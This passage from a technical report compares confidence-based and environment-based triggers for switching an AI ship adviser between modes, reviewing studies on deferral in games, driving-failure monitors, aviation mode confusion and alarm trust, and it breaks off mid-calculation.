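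The developer also has to measure time in a way that the live system could have used. *Last Step Matters* reports AUROC at fractions of a completed attempt, but nobody knows that an attempt is half finished until it ends. For an advisory system, AUROC at 10, 7 and 4 minutes before the closest approach would show whether confidence becomes informative early enough for a switch to be useful.

A trigger that fired at the start of every encounter would always have a large margin, so the developer should also count switches in encounters that required no decision. The drone experiments are a reason to also record what the operator did after each timely switch. If officers often read trigger B's recommendation 12 minutes ahead, turn to other work and miss the decision point, the 6-minute margin overstates how well trigger B works.

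## What happens when the two kinds of trigger are compared directly?

A fair comparison of two triggers keeps the model, the tasks, the help that follows a switch and the number of switches the same. The number of switches matters because a trigger that calls for help more often will usually look better. When Piatrashyn and colleagues tested ReDAct, calling the large model at random moments already produced most of the gain. The studies that come closest to meeting these conditions used a video game, text-based tasks and simulated driving, and all of them tested systems that act rather than advise.

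### Deferral by confidence in *Doom*

*System Switch* is Bailo's study of a fast model that plays *Doom* with occasional help from a slower reasoning model. It contains two tests, the first of which took place outside the game. Bailo collected 600 situations from 42 recorded games and asked several fast models which command to give next, such as attacking an enemy, picking up an item or opening a door. A rule-based program supplied the right answers.

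For each fast model, Bailo then handed the 30% of questions with the lowest confidence to the reasoning model. The reasoning model's accuracy on the whole set was 69%. As a control, Bailo handed over a random 30% instead and kept everything else the same.

| Fast model | AUROC of its confidence | Right without help | Right, random 30% handed over | Right, least confident 30% handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
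| Laya, base version | 0.89 | 56% | 60% | 75% |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.77 | 59% | 62% | 67% |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 60% | 63% | 62% |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.60 | 59% | 62% | 60% |

Kev 9B and Strands Decider were the most accurate of nine fast models that had no training on the game, but their confidence was no better than chance at picking which questions to hand over. Base Laya was slightly less accurate alone but much more accurate when it could hand questions over. A perfect selector that handed over only Base Laya's mistakes would have reached 76%. Across all nine models, each tested with the options in two orders, the gain over random deferral rose with AUROC (rank correlation 0.87).

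Part of this pattern comes from the order in which the program lists the options. It normally lists enemies first, then items, then doors, and the first option was correct in 41% of the questions. When Bailo shuffled the options, base Laya's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.72 and its gain over random deferral fell from 15 to 7 percentage points. The most accurate models no longer had the least informative confidence. Bailo had also picked the model and the deferral rate after seeing the results. Choosing them on half of the games and measuring the gain on the other half gave 13 points with the normal order and 8 with shuffled options.

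Calibration was a poor guide to which model to defer from. The models' developers had already applied temperature scaling, with mixed success. Clef-Flash and Kev 4B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the nine models, 0.10, but their AUROCs were only 0.68 and 0.70. Base Laya had an ECE of 0.16.

Base Laya was right in 98% of the situations that called for a fight and in none of those where the player should have headed for the exit. Its confidence was high in the first kind of situation and low in the second. Among situations of the same kind, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. The score therefore detected situations that the model handles badly. A designer who knew this could have written a rule about the situation instead, so for this model a confidence trigger and an environmental-state trigger would have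 switched modes in much the same situations. The rule would have to recognise the situation without being told the right answer, which the confidence score already did.

The link between AUROC and the benefit of deferral should also hold for an adviser that withholds weak recommendations, provided the officer does better than the adviser on the withheld cases. The size of the gain may be quite different, because the reasoning model had plenty of time in this test and wrote about 1,300 tokens per answer, whereas the game requires a decision every half second.

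### Low confidence against lack of progress

Bailo's second test compared the triggers while the game was running. Three versions of the program used the same fast model, reasoning model, instructions and map. The first called the reasoning model when confidence was low, the second when the player made no progress, and the third in either case. The reasoning model's plan stayed in effect until the game reported it done or impossible, the player took a burst of damage, or 45 seconds had passed. The table gives averages over three 180-second games. The last row shows a control that used the combined trigger but always responded with the command to explore.

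| Version | Map cells covered | Doors opened | Deaths | Calls for help | Decisions following a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 | None | None |
| Low confidence | 66 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 7 | 28% |
| Lack of progress | 83 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 4 | 18% |
| Either | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 7 | 26% |
| Either, with a fixed command | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 14 | 77% |

With the progress trigger, the program covered more of the map with fewer calls, but three games are too few to distinguish this from chance. Without any help, the program covered 77 cells, which is between the results for the two triggers. It did not reach the exit in any game. Bailo finds that the choice of trigger affected when the program asked for help, but not how the games turned out.

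The fixed command did as well as the reasoning model on cells and doors, so most of the benefit seems to come from committing to explore. The comparison was not exact, because the player spent far more of the game following the fixed command. The player also died more often under the fixed command, and did so again when base Laya was the fast model (3.7 deaths per game against 0.7). Bailo cautions that differences in deaths could be noise.

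The delays and errors that followed each call to the reasoning model probably mattered more than the timing of the call. The model took so long that its plans typically started from a game state that was 9 to 29 seconds old. In 17 of the 25 cases where a closed door stopped a plan, it wrongly concluded that the player needed a key. The description it received did not distinguish closed doors from locked ones. Bridge officers have more time, since two ships closing at 15 knots come only 0.12 nautical miles nearer in 29 seconds, but good timing would not correct advice that misreads the situation.

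The low-confidence trigger also relied on a mediocre signal. The fast model in these games was the typed-decisions version of Laya, which Bailo had chosen after a small pilot. Its ECE was 0.29, and outside the game, deferring based on its confidence had gained only 5 points over random deferral. Base Laya had the most informative confidence, but the only trigger it was tested with was the combined one. On its own, it stood still throughout all three games. With the combined trigger it covered 66 cells, and low confidence caused 17 of its 28 calls. Nobody has yet compared a trigger based on base Laya's confidence alone with the progress trigger in play.

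### Repeated actions as a trigger

In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a single progress trigger on many more tasks. Their program, LoopRoute, normally lets actions be chosen by Jev, the one-pass decision model whose confidence missed errors caused by an out-of-date summary. If Jev proposes an action that it has already carried out twice in the same observed state, LoopRoute discards the proposal and lets a language model choose the next two actions. Jev then takes over again.

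In one household task, the agent had to cool a tomato and put it in a microwave. Jev put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. When it proposed to examine the microwave a third time in the same state, the language model took over, opened the door and took the tomato out. Jev finished the task at step 34. Without help, it was still repeating actions at the 100-step limit.

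The researchers used 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 100 navigation tasks in MapReader and 100 cooking games in TextWorld, all text-based. They repeated the experiment with seven language models. The table shows the share of tasks completed. Results that involved a language model are averaged over all seven.

| Set-up | Household | Navigation | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
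| Jev, with repeated actions replaced by its next-best choice | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| LoopRoute | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Language model throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the language model, LoopRoute made fewer requests to the model than running it alone required: 92% fewer on household tasks, 54% fewer on navigation and 64% fewer on cooking. The second row shows that detecting a loop doesn't ensure finding a way out of it. Replacing Jev's repeated choices cut repeated steps on the navigation tasks from 5,462 to 42, but 38% of those tasks still failed.

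#### Does the timing matter, or only the amount of help?

Yu and colleagues compared LoopRoute with letting a language model, GLM-5.3, take over at random moments, and adjusted how often the random takeovers happened. With about the same number of actions by the language model, the system completed 74% of the navigation tasks with random takeovers, compared with 99% with LoopRoute, and 75% of the cooking games, compared with 86%. On household tasks, where the researchers could not match the amount of help closely, the gap was between 1.5 and 3 points. ReDAct's confidence trigger had beaten random deferral by a similar 3 points on ALFWorld, although with different models. Random takeovers lasted one action and LoopRoute's lasted up to two, so longer takeovers may explain part of LoopRoute's advantage.

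Repetition was also associated with failure when Jev worked alone. Of the 137 tasks that Jev failed, 135 contained a repetition, compared with 24 of the 197 it completed. These figures overstate how useful repetition is as a warning, because nearly all of the failed attempts ran to the limit of 100 steps, and a long attempt has more chances to contain a repetition.

On 60 additional tasks, LoopRoute did best when it stepped in after two identical actions, completing 53 tasks with 833 requests to the language model. Stepping in after one also completed 53 but took 1,006 requests. Waiting for the stronger evidence of three identical actions reduced completions to 47 and took 975 requests, perhaps because there was more to put right by then.

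#### What a designer has to adjust

The repetition rule uses no confidence score, so the researchers kept the same threshold when they replaced Jev with other decision models. Six decision models, including Jev, completed between 0% and 85% of household tasks alone and between 93% and 97% with LoopRoute. Laya, the weakest, relied heavily on the language model, with 2,199 requests compared with 230 for Jev.

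Confidence thresholds vary much more. Bailo set the threshold at 0.30 for one version of Laya and 0.65 for the other, so that each fell at the same percentile of its model's scores. *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) uses 0.8 in its version of a system that shares control between a decision model and a language model.

The repetition rule would need a different adjustment at sea. A text game can return to exactly the same state, but the range and bearing of another ship change constantly. The designer would have to group these values into bands, and the wider the bands, the more situations would count as repeats. The adviser would also need to know whether the officer had followed its advice.

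### Adding a confidence trigger to the repetition rule

Yu and colleagues also tested whether adding a confidence trigger would improve LoopRoute. In this version, the language model took over if Jev repeated itself or its confidence was below 0.15. The 134 household tasks, the information given to the models, the language model and the length of each takeover stayed the same. Each version completed 127 tasks, including one that the other failed. The added trigger raised the number of requests from 230 to 399.

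The extra calls brought no net gain, but the test is weak evidence about confidence triggers in general because it never used confidence alone. The score was also not calibrated as a probability of being right, so the threshold of 0.15 had no clear meaning. As with adviser B, the designer would have to find a useful threshold by testing.

More calls to the language model were also unlikely to help, whatever triggered them. LoopRoute failed only seven tasks, and in all seven the language model had already taken over between 8 and 13 times. The same model completed 126 of the 134 tasks when it worked alone.

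The number of requests matters more for an adviser than it does in this comparison, where the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 per task. A language model handles each request equally well, but an officer who is interrupted nearly twice as often without any benefit may start to ignore the requests.

### Irreversible mistakes

The cooking games show the main weakness of the repetition rule. Some actions there cannot be undone, and ruining an ingredient the recipe needs makes the game unwinnable. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, LoopRoute reduced the games that ran out of steps from 43 to 2. But it lost 11 games after an irreversible action, compared with 3 when Jev played alone. Jev may have lost fewer simply because it got stuck before reaching the dangerous steps.

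Stronger language models did not solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra won all 100 games alone but only 83 as the helper in LoopRoute, and all 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev. LoopRoute could not call GPT-6 Astra before those actions because Jev had not yet repeated itself.

A ship's turn in a narrow channel can be just as irreversible. By the time an adviser detects that the turn has not improved the passing distance, there may be no room for another. Progress triggers have this weakness, but not all environmental-state triggers do, since one based on the time to the closest approach uses a prediction. A confidence score is also available before the first action. If Jev's confidence were low just before it ruined an ingredient, a confidence trigger could prevent the loss. Yu and colleagues report their confidence test only for the household tasks, where irreversible mistakes were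 not the problem.

### Input novelty in simulated driving

Research on self-driving cars has compared model uncertainty with input novelty. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, an input-novelty monitor that raises an alarm when camera images look unlike the driving network's training data. Its main component is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on sunny roads rebuilds sunny roads well and snowy roads badly, so the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels measures how unfamiliar the image is.

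The researchers set the threshold without any examples of failure. They fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. They then chose the value that errors would exceed 5% or 1% of the time under this distribution, the intended false alarm rate. SelfOracle compares this threshold with the average error over several images, so that a single odd frame does not cause an alarm.

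They tested several autoencoders with three driving networks on three simulated tracks, in sunshine and in rain, fog, snow and darkness. An alarm counted as a correct prediction only if it came in a window of about 3 seconds that ended more than 4 seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table shows the results for the autoencoder that predicted the most failures at the 5% setting, with false-alarm rates given as shares of windows.

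| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in normal driving | False alarms in altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the detailed results give 4.6%. In the altered conditions, only 28% of the alarms at the 5% setting came before a failure. A monitor that warned a driver would have to raise far fewer alarms. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so a rate of 4.6% means roughly 55 false alarms an hour in normal driving. A rate of 0.2% would mean two or three an hour, but the monitor would miss 44% of the failures.

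Predictions were nearly as good 6 seconds before a failure as closer to it, but the researchers warn that this may be a result of the test design. The weather on the tracks worsened gradually and remained unusual for long periods, so an alarm might have responded to the rain and not to the network's upcoming mistake.

### Model uncertainty against input novelty

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with two measures of model uncertainty, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. A deep ensemble is a group of networks that differ only in their random starting values and the order of their training images. Each network predicts a steering angle, and the spread of the angles measures the uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout instead runs one network many times, with different parts switched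 off at random.

The tests covered 265 failures in three groups. Some happened in extreme conditions such as snow at night, some in milder bad weather, and some in sunshine with driving networks that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. The table gives the share of failures detected and the precision, which is the share of alarms that were correct. Both are averages over the 3 seconds before each failure.

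| Failures | Ensemble of 50: detected / precision | Ensemble of 5: detected / precision | SelfOracle: detected / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme conditions | 100% / 100% | 100% / 42% | 95% / 72% |
| Milder bad weather | 90% / 91% | 89% / 91% | 84% / 44% |
| Faulty network, sunny weather | 93% / 98% | 92% / 100% | 57% / 65% |

SelfOracle performed best where the surroundings were most unusual, and in extreme conditions it raised fewer false alarms than the small ensemble. It performed worst when a faulty network drove on a familiar road, because the weather gave no sign of the fault. An adviser with a badly trained model would have the same weakness on a clear day at sea if novelty were its only trigger.

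The way researchers measured uncertainty mattered as much as the choice between uncertainty and novelty. Across all three groups, the best version of Monte Carlo dropout detected 92% of failures with a precision of 37%, while SelfOracle detected 79% with a precision of 60%. The two were almost equal on a combined score that gives more weight to detecting failures than to avoiding false alarms.

All the methods were tested on the same recorded failures and time windows, but the comparison was not perfectly even. Each method used the threshold that had worked best for it on the test data, so all the results are somewhat too good. The uncertainty scores were also not calibrated probabilities. The spread of steering angles measures how much the networks disagree, and Grewal and colleagues set the threshold from its distribution in normal driving.

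A more serious complication is that the scores came from new, reliable networks, which the researchers trained for the ensembles and ran on recordings of earlier drives. In the tests with faulty networks, the score appears to measure how much sound networks disagreed about images recorded while a faulty one was driving. That is closer to a second opinion than to the faulty network's own confidence. The result is useful for design, because an adviser could also consult independently trained models, but it does not show that a faulty model's own confidence drops when it is wrong.

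Both methods detected fewer failures when they had to predict them further ahead. One second before the failure, the large ensemble detected all failures and SelfOracle detected 94%. Three seconds before, they detected 84% and 64%. A car at 30 miles per hour travels about 40 metres in three seconds. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator to argue that this is enough to avoid a failure, and *EvoEye* (2026), a collision monitor for another driving system, uses the same 3-second horizon. Three seconds may be enough for automatic braking, but it leaves a person very little time to notice a warning, understand it and act. None of these studies measured lead times of several minutes, which a ship's officer needs.

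A newer study on robots also shows how much the choice of score matters. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) compared several scores for robots that learn by imitation, with thresholds based only on successful runs. In simulation, the best balanced accuracy averaged about 76%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that the monitor flags and the share of successes that it does not flag, so guessing would give 50%.

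### A distance rule beside an uncertainty monitor

Neither SelfOracle nor the ensembles measure how far away an obstacle is. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a paper on a safety layer for self-driving cars, comes closer to comparing triggers based on confidence with triggers based on the state of the environment. It shows the same driving system with different monitors. One is RSS, a set of rules for safe distances, and another monitors the planner's uncertainty about its candidate routes.

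In one encounter, a pedestrian stood in the car's lane. The car with the distance rule avoided a collision, but the car with the uncertainty monitor hit the pedestrian. The monitor required a warning to last for three updates in a row. This kind of requirement prevents chattering (rapid switching between modes), but here it suppressed the only warning, which was too short.

Neither monitor prevented collisions in a second encounter, in which animals crossed the road. The uncertainty monitor never triggered. The distance rule correctly requested braking, but the driving system scored its original plan higher and kept going, and later braking was not enough. The equivalent on a ship's bridge is an officer who sees a correct warning but holds course.

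These two examples can't show how often each trigger fails, both because there are only two and because they come from a paper that promotes a different monitor, which avoided both collisions. They do confirm that a model's confidence can be high in a dangerous situation, as in the ship example with the crossing vessel.

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) provides some further support for monitoring the physical state. Its tool computes where a simulated car could be in the near future, looks for near misses, and then searches for failures in similar situations. It exposed 38% more failures than a leading failure predictor and worked 1.4 times as fast. But it is meant to find faults before a car goes into service, so it did not have to decide when to warn somebody during a drive.

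### When the help comes from a person

None of these comparisons took place in a cockpit, in a clinic or on a ship's bridge, and no person received the case in any of them. People made the decisions in the drone experiments by Gartenberg and colleagues, but those experiments compared a trigger based on the surroundings with one that added eye-tracking data, and neither trigger used model confidence. The hospital study of COMPOSER involved nurses but did not compare triggers.

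Using a person instead of a language model as the helper could change the results considerably, because a trigger's value depends on how well the helper handles the cases it receives. In Bailo's test with recorded situations, handing 30% of base Laya's questions to the reasoning model raised overall accuracy by 19 percentage points. The reasoning model must therefore have been right about 63 points more often than base Laya on those questions. If a person were only 20 points better on the same questions, the same trigger would raise overall accuracy by 6 points.

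The cases that confuse a model may also be hard for people. Fog that makes the ship's adviser unsure also hides the other vessel from the officer. A confidence trigger would then hand over the cases in which the officer has least to add, while a range trigger would hand over a mixture of easy and hard ones. A language model can also read a full description of the task within seconds each time it is called, whereas an officer who has been busy with something else must first work out what the adviser was doing and why it has stopped.

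## Can the people using the system follow the change of mode?

Mode confusion occurs when a person acts as if a system were in one mode while it is in another. Research on it has concentrated on autopilots, but an advisory system can cause it too. Suppose the ship's adviser is in directive mode and recommends a turn to starboard. Its confidence falls below 0.7, and a confidence trigger returns it to alert mode, which removes the recommendation from the display. An officer who thinks the adviser is still in directive mode may conclude that the ship no longer needs to turn, when the recommendation disappeared only because the model's confidence fell.

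*Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) includes a second form of mode confusion, in which the crew misunderstands what the system does in a particular mode. It cites a study that attributed 184 incidents in NASA's aviation reporting system to problems with mode awareness.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who did much of the early research, define mode awareness as the ability to track and anticipate what a system does. They found gaps in pilots' understanding of their flight computers. Joshi and colleagues report that Sarter and Woods found most difficulties arose in unusual and urgent situations, such as an aborted take-off. Asaf Degani and colleagues developed a way to search for mode confusion before a system goes into service. They model both the machine and what its user believes about it, then look for unsafe situations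 in which the two differ.

A pilot can miss a wrong mode even while watching the instruments. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, asked 12 airline pilots to fly simulated landing approaches by setting a descent angle. On one approach, the experimenter instead triggered the mode that holds a vertical speed, and the aircraft descended too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not notice the high descent rate before the aircraft was well off its path.

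### What the pilot survey measured

Joshi and colleagues also quote a survey of 1,268 pilots, 73% of whom had inadvertently selected a wrong mode. The figures come from the Australian Bureau of Air Safety Investigation's *Advanced Technology Aircraft Safety Survey Report* (1998). Joshi and colleagues date the survey to 1999, probably because of a reprint by the Flight Safety Foundation.

The investigators distributed 5,023 forms through airlines in the Asia-Pacific region, and about a quarter came back. The percentages exclude two small groups, second officers and pilots of McDonnell Douglas aircraft.

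| Pilots' answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Had at some time selected the wrong mode by mistake | 73% |
| Some things about the automation still surprised them | 61% |
| Modes can change without adequate indication | 31% |
| Still did not understand some modes | 15% |
| Did not always know which mode the automatic flight systems were in | 11% |
| The flight computer had too many modes | 9% |

The 73% is weak evidence about triggers because it counts pilots who had ever made the mistake, which was their own selection and not a change by the system. The 31% is more relevant. In addition, 338 pilots described a specific difficulty with modes, and 21% of these descriptions concerned changes that were subtle, poorly indicated or not commanded by the pilot. One pilot wrote that complying with a controller's new heading during a descent made the autopilot revert to a vertical-speed mode that the pilot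 had not selected.

Pilots who had experienced problems may have been more likely to return the form, and the aircraft date from the 1980s and 1990s. But complexity remained a problem. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes Boeing researchers who counted about 25 modes in a typical transport aircraft. They found that some pilots wrongly assumed every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the flight plan. An advisory system with three modes should be easier to learn.

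### Can a person see the switch coming?

The main argument for environmental-state triggers here is that the person can often see the condition that sets them off. If the radar shows 18 minutes to the closest approach and the officer knows that alert mode starts at 15, they can expect the tone in three minutes. The officer can't see the model's confidence unless the adviser displays it, and confidence may drop because of a traffic detail the officer would consider unimportant.

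In *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, Byrnes and Sturton translated the international standard for adaptive cruise control into a formal model. Adaptive cruise control acts on its own, keeping either a set speed or a set distance from the car in front. They then used a program to search the model exhaustively for violations of four properties that make mode changes easier to follow.

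| Property | Requirement | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The current mode, the driver's input, the surroundings and the system's internal variables together determine the next mode | 46 | 24 |
| Consistent behaviour | The same, but using only the internal variables that the driver can see | 38 | 12 |
| Operator authority | When the driver gives an input, that input and the current mode determine the next mode | 8 | 8 |
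| Direct mode changes only | The mode changes only when the driver gives an input | 24 | 18 |

Violations of determinism prevent even a driver who knows the standard perfectly from predicting the mode. They come from gaps in the standard, not from changes in traffic. For example, the standard lets the car automatically leave Hold, its mode for standing still, but does not specify when this happens or which mode comes next. Manufacturers could close such gaps with more precise rules.

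Precise rules would not prevent the last kind of violation. The car switches between keeping its speed and following another car as traffic changes, so a driver who knows the rule still has to notice every relevant change on the road and keep track of any internal timers. Similarly, an officer busy at the chart table won't see the time to closest approach fall to 15 minutes.

The study involved no drivers, and its count of dangerous violations may be too high. The simulated cars start only 4.5 metres apart, and a confused driver takes 1.5 seconds to correct a mistake. If both cars start at the same speed and the one in front brakes at the model's maximum rate of 4.33 m/s², the gap shrinks in that time by

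½ × 4.33 × 1.5² = 4.9 metres

so the delay alone is enough to cause a collision. A driver who kept a normal distance would have more time.

For the ship's adviser, the four properties partly support the argument for environmental-state triggers. Both kinds of trigger change the mode without the officer's input, but a trigger based on the displayed passing distance and time meets the requirement of consistent behaviour. A confidence trigger can also formally meet it if the model always gives the same score for the same traffic, but an officer cannot work out a neural network's output by looking at the radar. If the score comes from randomly sampled answers, the same traffic can lead to different modes.

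Smoothing, delay timers and minimum dwell times reduce chattering, but they make an environmental-state trigger harder to follow because they add internal variables that the officer normally can't see. With a 60-second dwell time, the adviser may stay in alert mode after the radar shows that the danger has passed. A hidden condition can mislead a crew badly, as when the stall warning on Air France 447 restarted after the pilot took the correct action. Hysteresis is easier to follow because it depends only on the current mode and the displayed distance.

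Even experts can lose track of the conditions that trigger a mode change. Joshi and colleagues started with 19 known ways for a flight guidance system to enter Roll mode, the default mode for sideways control, and formal analysis revealed two more. Their method would also work for an advisory system. The designer states that the system can enter a mode only in the listed ways, and a program searches for a counterexample. The designer adds any counterexample to the list and repeats the search until the program finds no more.

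### Displaying the model's confidence

A designer can make a confidence trigger easier to understand by displaying the score. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter published an experiment with 30 instructor pilots and an advisory system that used a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. Each pilot flew 28 simulated approaches. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the others also saw its current confidence. Those who saw it had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

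Tove Helldin and colleagues found a similar benefit in 2013 with 59 drivers in a simulated self-driving car. Drivers who were shown the uncertainty about the car's ability to drive in snow took over faster when necessary, although they spent more time looking away from the road. In a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, showing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but did not by itself make their decisions more accurate.

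These experiments tested whether people used advice or automation better, not whether they could predict a change of mode. An officer who sees a score of 0.72 knows that the adviser is close to its threshold of 0.7, but not when, or whether, the score will cross it. The time to the closest approach is more predictable because it counts down steadily when neither ship manoeuvres. Displaying confidence can also do harm if the score is high when the advice is wrong, as it often was for Jev after an out-of-date summary.

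### Switches started by the person or by the machine

People can always anticipate a mode switch that they start themselves. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001), a report for NASA, compared such switches with automatic ones. The system in the study acted rather than advised, and the operator's performance triggered its automatic switches.

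In the first experiment, 17 students controlled the water levels in two simulated reservoirs while resetting gauges and responding to a coloured bar. A computer could take over the gauges. In one version, the student decided when to hand them over and take them back. In the others, the computer took over when the student's performance fell below set limits, and either the student or the computer switched back. The computer signalled each switch it made with a tone and a change in the mode display.

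Montgomery counted a mode error whenever a student tried to reset a gauge that the computer was already handling.

| Who switched | Mode errors per 100 display updates under automation |
|---|---|
| The student, in both directions | 1.4 |
| The computer took over and the student took back control | 6.1 |
| The computer, in both directions | 9.4 |

The error rate was therefore four to seven times as high when the computer started the switches, even though it announced them. But when the computer used performance on all three tasks as its trigger, 93% to 95% of gauge problems were corrected, compared with 86% when the students did the switching.

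The second experiment, with 18 students, tested a compromise. The computer sounded a tone when it was time to switch in either direction, but the student had to press a key to make the switch. Mode errors were no longer significantly more frequent than when the computer took over by itself and the student switched back. Montgomery suggests that involving the students removed the extra confusion of two-way switching, but this is an inference across two experiments with different students and difficulty levels. Students also corrected fewer gauge problems under the compromise, 89.5% compared with 95.1% when the computer took over by itself.

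### Guidance that adapts to the pilot's mental state

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested an advisory system whose trigger is hidden even from the person being measured. The system guides a pilot, who carries out each step of a checklist. A sensor under a virtual-reality headset measures blood oxygen in the front of the brain. A classifier uses this measurement to estimate whether the load on the pilot's working memory, attention and perception is too low, too high or about right. A language model then chooses among spoken, written and visual cues and sets the level of detail.

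Eight licensed pilots worked through nine preflight procedures in a simulated Black Hawk helicopter under three conditions: a paper checklist, guidance in randomly chosen formats, and adaptive guidance. An audible alert reported errors even when the pilots had only the checklist.

The pilots made about 55% more errors with adaptive guidance than with the checklist alone (p = 0.02). Adaptive and random guidance did not differ significantly (p = 0.82), so the extra errors may have come from the guidance rather than from the adaptation. The researchers suspect the pilots became complacent. The paper's abstract reports faster completion with adaptive guidance, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.30 against the checklist and 0.40 against random guidance).

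The classifier rated the load on working memory as about right more often with adaptive guidance than in the other two conditions. It found no such benefit for attention, and random guidance did best for perception. Participants viewed the adaptive system favourably in interviews, so users' opinions can be a poor guide to their error rates. One pilot said that after a mistake, the system gave the next action but did not make clear which step to go back to.

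*SafeSpect* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for an augmented-reality display that switches between a task view and a safety view for drone pilots. In simulated building inspections with 15 experienced drone users, the switching display reduced cognitive load and improved awareness of the situation without harming task performance. Neither study compared a confidence trigger with an environmental-state trigger, and the two used different tasks, displays and switching rules, so they don't show which trigger is easier to follow.

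### False switches, trust and compliance

A false switch interrupts people and also affects how they respond to the next one. Researchers distinguish between compliance, which means responding when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means trusting the system when it is silent. In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley reported an experiment with 32 students who used an imperfect monitoring aid. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas missed events seemed to reduce only reliance.

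James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found in 1995 that about 90% of their participants roughly matched their response rate to the percentage of alarms that were real. If three quarters of the alarms were real, these participants responded to about three quarters of all alarms. When people respond this way but can't tell real alarms from false ones, they ignore some of the real ones.

Suppose the ship's adviser switches to alert mode 20 times during a watch, and 15 of the switches are justified. An officer whose response rate matches the share of justified switches responds to 75% of them, including about 11 of the 15 justified ones. The designer then adds a confidence trigger that causes 20 more switches, all unnecessary. Only 37.5% of the switches are now justified, so the officer responds to about 6 of the 15 justified ones. A trained officer who can check the radar should do better,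 but the example shows how an additional trigger can make an adviser less effective even if it suppresses no warnings.

In a 2007 review of 20 studies, Wickens and Dixon estimated that a diagnostic aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than no aid. The figure is an average over many tasks, so it isn't a safe limit for a particular bridge. Students in the drone experiments by Gartenberg and colleagues looked at random cues far less often than at accurate ones. All of these studies concern alarms, cues or diagnoses, and a change of mode that silently alters the display may affect trust differently.

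### Announcing the switch, naming its cause and asking for consent

The Bureau of Air Safety Investigation recommended that aircraft manufacturers indicate mode changes more clearly, preferably with a distinct tone. One pilot in its survey preferred a display that flashed after a mode change to one that boxed the new mode. But Montgomery's students made mode errors despite a tone and a label, so an announcement alone isn't enough to prevent them. A tone for every minor change would also add to the alarms that officers learn to ignore.

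An announcement is more useful if it includes the cause. In 2015, Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested spoken messages in a simulated car that braked by itself. Drivers performed better when the message gave the reason for braking, such as an obstacle ahead, than when it only described the action. Messages that gave both the action and the reason led to the safest driving, but drivers liked them less.

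The cause of a mode change also determines what the officer on the bridge should do. If the message is "Vessel closer than 15 minutes", the officer should look at that vessel. If it is "Recommendation withdrawn: model unsure between two turns", the officer has to work out the manoeuvre. If the adviser has withdrawn its advice because a radar track is old, the officer should take a new bearing first. The message should come directly from the rule that triggered the change, because a language model asked to explain the change afterwards might give a plausible but wrong reason.

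Asking the officer to consent to a change of mode keeps the officer involved but takes time. If the adviser asked whether to display its recommendation and the officer took 90 seconds to answer, the delay would use up the 1-minute reserve in the earlier time budget and 30 seconds of the 2 minutes for deciding. Consent is better suited to switches to a less urgent mode. For example, when its confidence falls, the adviser could mark the recommendation as doubtful and keep it on the display until the officer dismisses it.

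The designer must also decide what happens when the officer chooses a different mode from the one the trigger would set. Byrnes and Sturton suggest that cruise control should give system errors the highest priority, followed by the driver's input and then changes in the surroundings. If a ship's adviser applied the same order to all traffic at once, an officer who returned it to routine mode could silence an alert about a vessel that had just crossed the limit. The designer can avoid this by applying the officer's choice only to vessels the officer has already acknowledged.

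## How can the two kinds of trigger be combined and tested?

A designer can use model confidence and the state of the environment together. There are four main ways to combine them:

- Either trigger suffices. The ship's adviser leaves routine mode if a vessel is too close or if confidence is too low.
- Both triggers must fire. The adviser leaves routine mode only if a vessel is too close and confidence is too low.
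- The state sets the confidence threshold. The adviser reacts to low confidence, but its threshold is higher in a narrow channel than in open water.
- The state sets a minimum level of caution. Low confidence can raise the adviser above that level, but high confidence can't bring it below.

### The arithmetic of "either" and "both"

Suppose the environmental-state trigger gives a false alarm in 2% of the encounters that need no switch, and misses 10% of those that do. For the confidence trigger, the figures are 5% and 30%. If the two triggers' errors are independent, the probability that both make the same error in an encounter is the product of their individual probabilities.

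When either trigger suffices, the adviser avoids a false alarm only if both triggers stay quiet, and it misses an encounter only if both miss it:

false alarms = 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%

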